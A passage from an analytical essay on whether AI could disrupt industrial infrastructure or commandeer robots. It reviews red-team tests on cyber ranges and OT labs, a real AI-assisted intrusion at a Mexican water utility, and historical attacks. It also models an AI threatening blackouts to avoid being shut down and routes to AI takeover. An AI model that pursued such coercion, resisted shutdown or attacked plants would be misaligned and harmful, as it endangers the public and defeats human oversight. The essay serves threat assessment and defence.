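Suppose an intruder stops the pump in the example. If the tank is full, nobody in the town may notice for hours, and a second pump may start by itself, so the command could work without interrupting the water supply. The intruder would have to know about the tank and the second pump to cut off the water, and would have to know far more to supply the right amount of water to the right places, as the operators do.

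Attempts to read data from industrial devices are also much more common than attempts to control them. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated read requests, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change data came from one machine, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

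### Attacks on simulated plants

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant, to test the plant's defences. They estimated that Claude cut the work from several weeks to three hours. When one of its tools failed, Claude found another known method that did the same job. But Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that the researchers had built the tools and chosen the attacks, so the result mainly shows that Claude made the work faster.

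AISI, a British institute, has given models less help. It tests them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirmed that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of the same model hadn't completed it in AISI's tests, so the improvement didn't require a new product.

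Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, because three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The conditions were also easy. AISI describes its two ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access, and says the results don't show how models would do against defended real-world systems.

A model that fails on a range can simply start again, whereas a failure in a real plant may alert somebody. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the intruder out for good. If the intruder keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

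$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7d}.$$

If no failure raises the alarm, the intruder is certain to succeed eventually. If half of failures do, the chance of success is 46 percent, and if nine in ten do, it is 32 percent. These detection rates are invented. Detection helps a country less if it has many similar plants. An attacker who doesn't care which plant it hits could attack 100 of them once each and expect 30 successes, unless the first victims warned the others.

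Models have since broken into a better-defended network, though not one at a plant. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had breached "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with a hardened office network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

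Almost anyone could afford that, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network. A mistake in setting up a router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can evade a capable security team.

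*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an earlier study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, suggests that such a team would matter. It found in June that AI agents varied widely from run to run, struggled with long sequences of steps and left warning signs when they faced active defences. Newer models have probably overcome some of these weaknesses, since Zero Energy required long sequences of steps. Zero Energy doesn't show whether they now leave fewer warning signs.

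### The robotic arm in Virginia

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, tested models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, has an isolated network that imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices including controllers, control-room software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two leading models, which it didn't name, and published its findings on 6 October 2026. Operators told the models the network's boundaries and gave them some general direction, but no engineering documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

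The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. InfoCom reports that the model had first worked out the arm's protected zones and limits of movement.

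The models also recovered from mistakes. In one test, a model trying to change what the operators saw altered the wrong version of their display. When nothing happened, it found out which version the control room was using and succeeded on the next try. The model also recognised that it could command the equipment while it made "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was the model's inference, and that the test didn't show that a real operator would have believed false readings.

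Moving the arm is a physical effect, so it takes an intruder past the second row of the table, but it's less clear how far into the third. The test required only a controlled movement, while an arm in a car factory has to weld one particular seam on every car. All eight objectives were met, but not on every run, because the defences sometimes held. The approval rule also makes it harder to judge how independently the models acted, since a person saw every risky step before the model took it and could have stopped a bad one.

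Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. It sells OT security services, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a product for misleading AI attackers that the firm launched alongside another report on the danger they pose. The firm also chose the test's objectives and built its environment, so an independent laboratory would have to repeat the test to show how widely the findings apply. But AISI, which sells no such product, has found similarly fast progress on office networks.

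### A broken controller and plans on paper

Researchers at another security company, Forescout, had already built a working attack on one industrial controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that the adaptation took eight hours, during which the researchers had to steer Claude away from false leads. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, said the AI had needed a person's help to focus on what to attack and how. Claude then tried to improve the attack and broke the controller.

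The researchers lost one controller. An intruder who did the same in a working plant might cause a stoppage, which could be the aim, but would also lose the use of the device and give operators a reason to investigate. An attacker can avoid this by buying the same model of controller to practise on. An AI would have to pay for the equipment and find a person to set it up. Forescout got its best results from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so newer models might need less time and help.

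Frenos, which sells software for assessing the security of industrial networks, tested AI models on planning attacks, not carrying them out. It gave ten models information about water and power systems and ran 16,980 tests, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models had to make a single decision in 13,884 tests and produce a complete attack plan in 2,520. The other 576 tests were simulated runs.

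| Models tested by Frenos | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
| --- | --- |
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The headline figure of 90 percent therefore applies to three of the ten models. It doesn't mean an attack would work 90 percent of the time, because nobody tested the plans on a real plant. Frenos itself said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also said the study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

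Like Booz Allen, Frenos benefits when plant owners worry about AI. But even if Frenos was generous about what counted as workable, the gap between the commercial and downloadable models is useful to know. The best planners in this study were all commercial models. A company can cut off an attacker's access to those, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The water utility near Monterrey

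The best-documented attempt to reach a real plant with AI's help took place in Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's account of industrial attacks counts nine, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 plus a water utility, which supplies water and drainage to the area around Monterrey. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, analysed more than 350 of them.

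Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write most of the software for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to map it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the plant's monitoring and control systems. Nobody had told it anything about industrial systems, but it identified the server as important and looked for a way in.

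Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Claude gave an attacker who knew nothing about water systems a new target. According to Help Net Security, the attacker had been looking for data to steal until Claude pointed out the way to the plant. But a person chose the organisations, ordered the search of the network and told Claude to attack the server. The case is therefore evidence of how much AI can help a human intruder, but not much evidence of whether an AI would start such an attack by itself.

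Dragos concluded that AI had greatly shortened the work but contributed no new industrial techniques, and said it had not seen attackers with autonomous AI capable of disrupting infrastructure. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would profit from a scarier conclusion, which makes this one more credible. Rahul Powar, who runs a different security company, said the case showed that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero", according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. His claim is hard to reconcile with an attack that failed at a login page.

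The attacker also depended on AI models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*). A developer could similarly cut off an AI acting for itself, as long as the AI ran on the developer's computers.

### The warning about industrial controllers

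The joint US advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned that by August 2026 unnamed attackers were using AI to write programs that could read and change data on a widely used family of controllers. The attackers disguised these programs as ordinary monitoring software. They mostly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

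The agencies thought the attackers were probably learning about particular controllers and plants so they could disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. People directed this campaign too, and the AI wrote code for them, which was a smaller role than Claude had near Monterrey.

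Other attackers caused damage in 2026, with no public evidence that AI helped them. Suspected Iranian hackers attacked drinking-water and sewage utilities in 12 US states, by Cybersecurity Dive's count. They changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to see what their systems were doing. Some utilities briefly suspended service or had sewage floods. Attackers also put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days, according to Help Net Security. These attacks show that intruders can reach OT without AI, so the failure near Monterrey was not inevitable.

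### Why access isn't enough

Attackers want to damage industrial plants, and many controllers are easy to reach, but serious physical damage is still rare. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Its researchers called many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security concludes from the review that attackers lack knowledge of industrial processes more than they lack access.

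In the clearest example, an intruder changed valve settings in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, which sent liquid carbon dioxide into the compressors and destroyed them. Almost anyone connected to an unprotected controller can move a valve, but it takes a refrigeration engineer to know which valves will ruin a compressor.

The survey's example of failure is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It was supposed to check whether it had reached the right kind of target, but an error in that check made it delete itself. The code meant to change how a plant ran was also unfinished. Only the part that spread the malware on USB drives worked properly.

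Another piece of malware, fast16, shows how much knowledge a few attackers have had. Its main components date from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering software rather than controlling machinery, and it targeted very specific simulations, including some at densities that uranium or plutonium reaches only inside a nuclear weapon. Its developers must have understood weapon design well enough to know which results to corrupt.

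These cases don't support the argument equally well. The mistake that stopped ZionSiphon was an ordinary programming error that someone with no knowledge of water treatment could have fixed. The malware's unfinished part is better evidence, though its developers may have just released it too early. At the food plant, knowledge is the most likely explanation, but an intruder who opened every valve in reach might have destroyed the compressors by luck. The attacks on American utilities are a bigger problem for the argument, because they caused floods and pressure losses mostly by taking control away from the operators. An attacker who is satisfied with any disruption can do that without understanding the plant.

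Process knowledge matters most to an attacker who wants one particular result. An AI trying to gain power would often want such a result, because it would want some machines to stop and others, including those that supply its electricity, to keep running.

### How much of the missing knowledge AI has

Anyone with a good language model can now get general engineering knowledge easily. Textbooks and manuals explain what liquid does to a gas compressor, and a model can explain it in seconds, even to an intruder who might not have known to ask. Current models also easily find mistakes like ZionSiphon's programming error. Help Net Security sees the Monterrey case as the start of this change, since Claude recognised an industrial gateway for someone who didn't know what it was.

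Much of what operators know about their plant isn't in any textbook. They may know, for example, that two pumps share a power supply, that one gauge always reads high, or that a valve shown on the drawings was removed years ago. An AI would have to learn this from the plant's documents, from live readings or by experimenting on the plant.

Documents are the easiest way for an AI to learn how a plant works, provided they are on a computer and still accurate. Readings take longer, but they can also reveal a lot. If the level in a tank rises whenever a certain pump runs, the pump probably feeds that tank. The US agencies think the attackers in their advisory were using access to controllers in this way, to understand the plants before trying to disrupt them. But readings from normal operation may not show what happens in the rare event the intruder wants to cause, and experimenting to find out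 could trip an alarm or, as Forescout found, break the equipment.

Feedback from a plant is usually better than feedback from a hired worker, because sensors report within seconds and a worker can stage photographs. Sensor readings can still be wrong, and defenders can falsify them. Booz Allen's product uses this kind of deception to lead AI attackers towards decoys and away from valuable systems. The firm claims that, in its own tests of the product, such methods cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 percent.

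Destroying a machine also takes less knowledge than running it. A saboteur may need to know only one limit that the machine can't exceed without breaking. The operator of a water plant has to keep every machine within all of its limits each day, and also has to order chemicals, replace worn seals and respond to storms. Sabotage can still be difficult. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, took a great deal of knowledge, and its creators reportedly practised on real centrifuges first. An AI that took over a water plant could control the equipment for a while, but it would depend on the staff to keep the plant working, and they would probably stop cooperating once they discovered that an AI was giving the orders.

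An AI that the owners had installed would start with much more access than one that had to break in. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, official guidance for companies installing such AI, warns that models may gradually stop matching the process they describe and that AI may bypass safety procedures. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* announced Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and AI agents in power systems.

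An AI used to run a plant more efficiently would need the plant's documents, months of sensor readings and permission to send at least some commands. By doing that job, it could learn most of what outsiders don't know about how the plant's processes work. Whether it could use that knowledge against the owners would depend on which commands they let it send and how closely they watched the results.

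Kaspersky's researchers worry about a slower version of this. They think industrial companies are already asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually exploit the knowledge that builds up there. This could only happen if the developers trained models on the conversations or someone stole them. Even then, a model would more easily learn problems common to thousands of plants than the layout of any one plant.

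### What slowed the models down

In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls, network zones, and security software on individual computers delayed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got past such obstacles by changing methods or finding another route.

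Separation protects controllers better when fewer routes lead to them. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise owners to keep controllers off the internet, separate the office network from the plant's, and use one-way gateways where the plant only needs to send data out. The agencies add that owners may not realise a contractor has remote access to their controllers. Benny Czarny, whose company OPSWAT sells security products, told Infosecurity Magazine that the advisory's main lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems rather than rely on better detection of AI. The agencies' advice isn't new, which suggests that many owners have trouble following it. At the end of August, the White House launched a programme in which private experts help water utilities protect their operational technology.

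Physical controls are harder to get around. If local control is set by a switch on the cabinet, an AI can't flip that switch by writing better code. It would need someone at the site to do it. A stranger would have to get past the fence and explain why they were there. An employee could do it more easily, but would also be more likely to understand what the request meant.

None of this shows how the models would fare against alert human defenders in a plant. In April 2026, more than 4,000 experts from 41 countries took part in the Locked Shields exercise in Tallinn, where they defended simulated national infrastructure against attack. The SANS Institute built part of the exercise from nearly 70 real pieces of industrial control equipment. Adding AI attackers to an exercise like this would test them much better than an undefended range does.

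Defenders would have to be quick. When AISI's agents misbehaved on the live internet in July, its staff stopped them within an hour of the alert. That is a good response, but an hour is more than three times as long as Booz Allen's fastest run. People may therefore be too slow to prevent the first harmful command, though they could prevent later ones by disconnecting the network and, where the equipment allows it, running the plant by hand. At the Israeli food plant, the intruder also changed the controller's password, which locked the operators out. Engineers still had access to the machinery, and it took them most of a week to rebuild the refrigeration system.

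## What disrupting infrastructure can and cannot achieve

An attacker that can stop a power station or a waterworks may want to destroy equipment, delay the work it does, demand something in return for ending the attack, or take over the equipment and run it. Cyberattacks have destroyed machines, caused delays and extracted ransoms, but no publicly known cyberattack has let the attacker run somebody else's plant for long against the owner's will.

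| Attack | What happened | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Malware reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran had to replace the machines |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | 230,000 people lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | 75 minutes |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | The owner shut a major fuel pipeline after criminals locked its office computers | Five days |
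| Clayton County, Georgia, July 2026 | Water pressure dropped and the utility told customers to boil water | Hours |
| Small gas-fired generator, Britain, July 2026 | The generator stopped | Four days |

Russia used soldiers to take lasting control of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022. The soldiers kept many of the Ukrainian staff at work, but the plant stopped supplying electricity that September.

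Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, counted 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The true number may be higher, since many victims don't have to report attacks. The count also doesn't show how much attackers could do, because they may be holding back. An analyst told TechTarget that criminals avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and the article adds that states probably fear retaliation. An AI trying to seize power wouldn't have a criminal business to protect, but it would have plenty to fear from retaliation.

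### Long preparation and short outages

The Stuxnet malware, which the US and Israel reportedly built, was designed to work slowly. Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about it, described its operation in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026). Stuxnet disturbed some of the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant for short periods, weeks apart, while it showed the control room old readings from normal operation. Engineers knew they had a problem but couldn't find the cause, and three years passed before anyone discovered the malware. The sabotage caused a delay and looked like bad engineering, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2025 the US bombed the plant.

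The Ukrainian blackouts were more open and much shorter. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer reconstructs both from interviews and forensic reports. For the first, Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, began sending deceptive emails to energy companies in May 2014. The group needed five months to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. Then it disconnected about 30 substations, jammed the companies' phone lines and, 90 minutes later, tried to wipe their computers. The attack had taken 19 months to prepare, but staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

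The hackers were also lucky to get that far, because all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and none had acted on it.

Sandworm spent another year on the Kyiv attack and built malware that could, in theory, have caused lasting damage to equipment. But the hackers got some network addresses wrong, so the damaging part never worked. The grid operator had learned from the previous year's attack and switched to manual control faster.

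### The attacks of July 2026

The people who attacked American water utilities in July 2026 needed far less preparation. Security experts told CBS News that many of the controllers the attackers reached were connected directly to the internet, often without passwords (*America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*). In Minnesota alone, the attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in two days. According to a state memo quoted in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has US officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026), they were probably trying to cause a loss of pressure that could let contamination into the supply.

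The cyberattacks on US water systems caused no contamination. The city of Braham lost its well and treatment plant until operators restored them, but Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their water running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Clayton County's utility, which serves 300,000 customers, had one of the more serious disruptions. US officials suspect Iran but have not formally blamed anyone, partly because another country could have staged the attacks to look Iranian.

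The British generator was down for longer than any of the water systems described above, but it mattered less. LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* reports that no foreign hacking group had completely shut down a British generator before. A government source called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to Business Today's *Landmark hit*, and the public did not notice the owner's four days of lost output. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that nobody had released any information about how the attackers did it, so it is hard to say whether they could do the same to a larger plant.

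Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these 2026 disruptions to AI. AI may still have helped without investigators finding or announcing it.

### Why attackers can't have everything at once

Maschmeyer explains the disappointing results by comparing hackers to spies. Both work in secret through someone else's system, and both usually fail once the owner finds them. A hacker has to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control and keep it until the attack takes effect.

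This makes it hard to achieve speed, intensity and control together. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effect. Intensity is how badly the attack harms each target and how many targets it hits. Control is the attacker's control over the system and over the consequences of interfering with it. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Attacking more systems gives more people a chance to notice. Avoiding mistakes and unwanted damage takes more study and usually means attacking fewer targets.

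Maschmeyer tests the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2014, hackers spent about two months preparing to disrupt a presidential election, but they overlooked the election commission's backups, and the vote went ahead. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data in 2017, took six months and measurably reduced Ukraine's economic output. Maschmeyer counts it as the only one of the five with significant strategic value, but it spread far beyond its targets. The July 2026 water attacks, which came after the article, also fit the pattern, since they hit many places quickly but the attackers had little control over the results.

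The comparison between the two blackouts is less convincing. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for the Kyiv attack, but the first 19 were also preparation for the 2015 attack. Sandworm therefore took only 12 additional months to prepare the more ambitious attack. So an attacker that learns can attempt more in less time, even if this attempt failed.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the Stuxnet case to argue that turning access into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people think. If so, cyberattacks would slightly increase the power of strong countries over weak ones. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, which supports his argument.

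But much of that effort went into secrecy. An analysis quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and warns that later attackers may not need a state's resources. Zetter similarly told Congress that Iran's hackers couldn't build another Stuxnet but could cause damage without one. Lindsay's argument is therefore strong for precise, hidden sabotage but weak for crude disruption. An AI would save most of that cost if it didn't hide its attack, but people would then start looking for it.

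States also have other ways to use force when hacking isn't enough. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with troops and local allies, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that its cyber operations contributed. An AI without soldiers or robots couldn't occupy territory after causing an outage.

### What cheaper expertise would change

Fourteen of Sandworm's first 19 months went into learning how the equipment worked. This is skilled labour, and AI models have done similar work in laboratories within hours. If AI had made that stage ten times faster and changed nothing else, the preparation would have taken

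$$5 + \frac{14}{10} = 6.4 \text{ months}.$$

AI could shorten the remaining five months as well, and copies of it could study hundreds of plants at once. The US agencies that warned about attacks on Siemens controllers wrote that AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Attacking many targets at once used to require a large team of specialists, but AI may soon remove that requirement.

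Other delays don't depend on labour. Sandworm had to wait for an employee to open an attachment. An intruder who wants to see how a plant behaves in a winter storm has to wait for a storm, unless the plant has good records. Every additional target also gives another set of defenders a chance to find the intruder, and they can use AI in the search.

Even with perfect preparation, the attackers in Ukraine might not have kept the power off longer, because staff restored it by hand. Easier access to expertise therefore probably does more to help attackers act quickly and hit many targets than to help them keep control. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replies to a critic that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This would probably apply to an AI trying to stop people from shutting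 it down, since few goals are more important or urgent.

### Manual operation and the shortage of crews

Manual operation works because a person at the site can often open a valve or close a circuit breaker without the computer. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (News, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency told water utilities to keep this ability. Manual operation doesn't help if the attack has broken the pump, or if the company no longer employs anyone who knows how to run it by hand.

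However, an AI could attack so many sites that there wouldn't be enough people to staff them. Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai warned after the British attack that the next one could hit several small operators at once. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, since a week has 168 hours and each works 40. A utility with 20 normally unattended pumping stations would need 84 people to watch them all.

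Repairs can fall behind too. If *N* plants each need one crew for *t* days and there are *c* crews, the repairs take about

$$\frac{N \times t}{c} \text{ days}.$$

Suppose a state has ten repair crews. If each repair takes a day, the crews can fix 30 plants in three days, but 1,000 plants would take 100 days. If an attack destroys equipment and each repair takes a month, even 30 plants would take three months. Destroying equipment at many sites would therefore be much worse than switching it off. Large transformers can take years to replace, because few factories make them and utilities keep few spares.

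The formula overstates the difficulty of recovery in some ways. Crews can leave the least important sites until last, neighbouring utilities can lend staff, and most stations don't need someone there all day. If the same attack has disabled hundreds of identical controllers, engineers only need to work out the fix once. The formula understates the difficulty in other ways, because a wide blackout also disrupts the phones and fuel supplies that crews need, and an intruder who still has access can undo their work.

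Even a very large blackout can be short. On 28 April 2025 an accidental blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and grid operators had restored nearly all the power by the next morning. But the equipment was mostly intact, and nobody was trying to stop the operators. Recovering from an attack on that scale would be much harder with an intruder still in the network, and there has been no such case to learn from.

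### Threatening an outage to get something else

An attacker might get more from the threat of an outage than from the outage itself. For example, after criminals encrypted its office computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down its own pipeline as a precaution and paid them about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The decryption program they supplied was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups. The FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin.

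To get what it wants, a threat has to be credible, the attacker has to be able to repeat it, and the victim has to be able to meet the demand. Suppose that refusing leads to a loss *L* with probability *p*. Giving in costs *C*, but there is still a chance *q* that the attacker breaks the deal and carries on as if the victim had refused. Giving in is then the cheaper choice if

$$C < p(1 - q)L.$$

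With invented figures of $50 million for *L*, 0.9 for *p* and 0.2 for *q*, the right-hand side is $36 million, and paying $4.4 million looks sensible. (A company that pays may also attract other criminals, which the formula ignores.)

An AI that demanded to be left running would be asking for much more than a ransom. A victim pays a ransom once, but officials would have to obey this demand every day, and they could promise to do so while secretly preparing to shut the AI down. If they believed that giving in would let the AI become strong enough to overpower them, *C* would be enormous and *q* close to 1, and the threat of an outage lasting a few hours would not justify giving in. A demand would be more likely to succeed if it were smaller, such as leaving one data centre alone for a month, or if one frightened manager could meet it in secret.

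Repeating the threat also uses up the means of carrying it out. An AI with hidden access to 100 plants might attack ten to prove its power and lose access to them. If worried owners then found and closed half of the remaining intrusions, the AI would have access to 45 plants. After two more rounds like this, it would have access to about four.

Real defenders may be slower than that. Attackers exploited Rockwell Automation controllers in April 2026 and US authorities warned about them, but many utilities still had controllers of that brand exposed to the internet in July. An AI that kept finding new weaknesses could also replace the access it lost, so it could keep repeating its threat for longer, but its demand would be no easier to accept.

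### The AI needs electricity too

A general blackout would also hurt an AI, because it needs electricity to run and cool its computers. Large data centres usually have backup generators, but a diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore use about 600,000 litres a day, or around 17 large tanker lorries, while hospitals and water utilities would want the same diesel. An attack on the local waterworks could also harm data centres that use water for cooling.

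This dependence makes the threat of a general blackout less credible, because carrying it out could shut down the AI that made it. The threat is most believable when the AI expects people to switch it off anyway. Officials who understood this might try to cut off the AI's power without warning.

An AI with copies in several countries could survive a blackout in one of them, as long as the other governments let it keep running. It could also try to black out a region while sparing its own data centres. But this would require precise control, which Maschmeyer considers hardest to combine with a fast, large attack. Grid engineers could also still disconnect the data centres by hand.

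A separate power supply would help more. Some data centres already generate electricity on site with gas turbines, so they could keep running through a blackout as long as gas kept arriving and somebody serviced the turbines. But a private power plant is easy to find, and an opponent could close the gas line or attack the plant's controls. The British generator that hackers stopped also ran on gas, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’*.

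## Taking control of robots, vehicles and drones that already exist

Even a data centre with its own gas turbine needs people to service the turbine and replace failed cooling pumps. An AI that had lost the cooperation of its staff would need machines to do these jobs, and the quickest way to get them would be to use ones that people have already built. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for them to use.

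### What there is to control

The best-known figure is five million robots in factories worldwide, more than double the number seven years earlier, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, a trade body, also publishes sales of other robots, and LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports these. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) estimates the fleet of Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars. China's aviation regulator counts more than 4.788 million registered drones, according to 每日经济新闻's *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026).

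| Machines | Number | What the number counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In use worldwide in 2025 |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | Sold in 2025 |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Sold in 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | Sold in 2025 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 4,000 to 4,500 | In use in October 2026 |
| Drones in China | 4.79 million | Registered by mid-2026 |

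The service-robot figures come from 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

Most of these machines can do much less than a reader might expect from their numbers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm that moves in at least three axes. It needn't have wheels, a camera or a hand. Most such arms stand on fixed bases behind safety fences and repeat one programmed task. Of the new ones, 59 percent move parts or load other machines and 16 percent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. An intruder who took over a welding arm in a car factory could weld only what somebody had placed within its reach.

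Consumer robots are mostly household machines such as vacuum cleaners. Nearly half of professional service robots move goods. A Waymo car can cross a city without a driver. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, the fleet of about 3,000 cars made 500,000 paid trips a week in spring 2026, or about 24 trips per car per day. That is a lot of driving under software control, but someone else has to load any cargo.

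Drones spend nearly all their time on the ground, and an AI can't launch one that is stored with a flat battery. China's registered drones flew 45.3 million hours in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China's registered UAVs jump 51 pct in 2025* (2026). That is about 14 hours for each of the 3.29 million drones registered at the end of that year.

Humanoids come closest to general-purpose workers, but many of those sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work. Research institutions bought them, or companies used them to collect data for training AI, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were trying out a few or a few dozen per plant. Suppose, generously, that all 7,000 worked as well as people for 20 hours a day. They would replace

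$$\frac{7{,}000 \times 20 \times 7}{40} = 24{,}500$$

people on a 40-hour week. Karnofsky's several hundred million AI workers would have to share each humanoid among at least 40,000 of them. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, which would improve the ratio without changing the picture much.

### From a plan to a motor command

A language model can write correct instructions for replacing a pump. To carry them out, a robot has to turn a line such as "undo the four bolts" into electric currents in its motors.

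Software first estimates where each bolt is relative to the robot's hand, using images and distances from cameras and other sensors. The planner, usually a language model, then chooses the next step, such as fitting a wrench to the nearest bolt. A second program handles the movement. In many recent robots this is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into a rapid series of small movements. Simpler controllers in the joints convert each movement into motor current, and sensors measure where the arm went so that the software can correct any error.

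The planner is too slow to do all of this itself. If a large language model takes two seconds to respond and the arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, the hand travels half a metre before the next correction. If the wrench slips in the meantime, the VLA model has to deal with it.

Small errors also matter more than they do on a screen. With a reach of 80 centimetres, an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the hand by

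$$80 \times \sin(1^\circ) \approx 1.4 \text{ centimetres},$$

which is enough to miss the bolt completely. A camera on the wrist can correct the error if it can see the bolt, but oil, shadow or the robot's own arm may be in the way. Zhu and Cai point out that calibration drifts, parts wear, and two nominally identical machines may need different movements for the same instruction. Software can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nothing restores a stripped thread.

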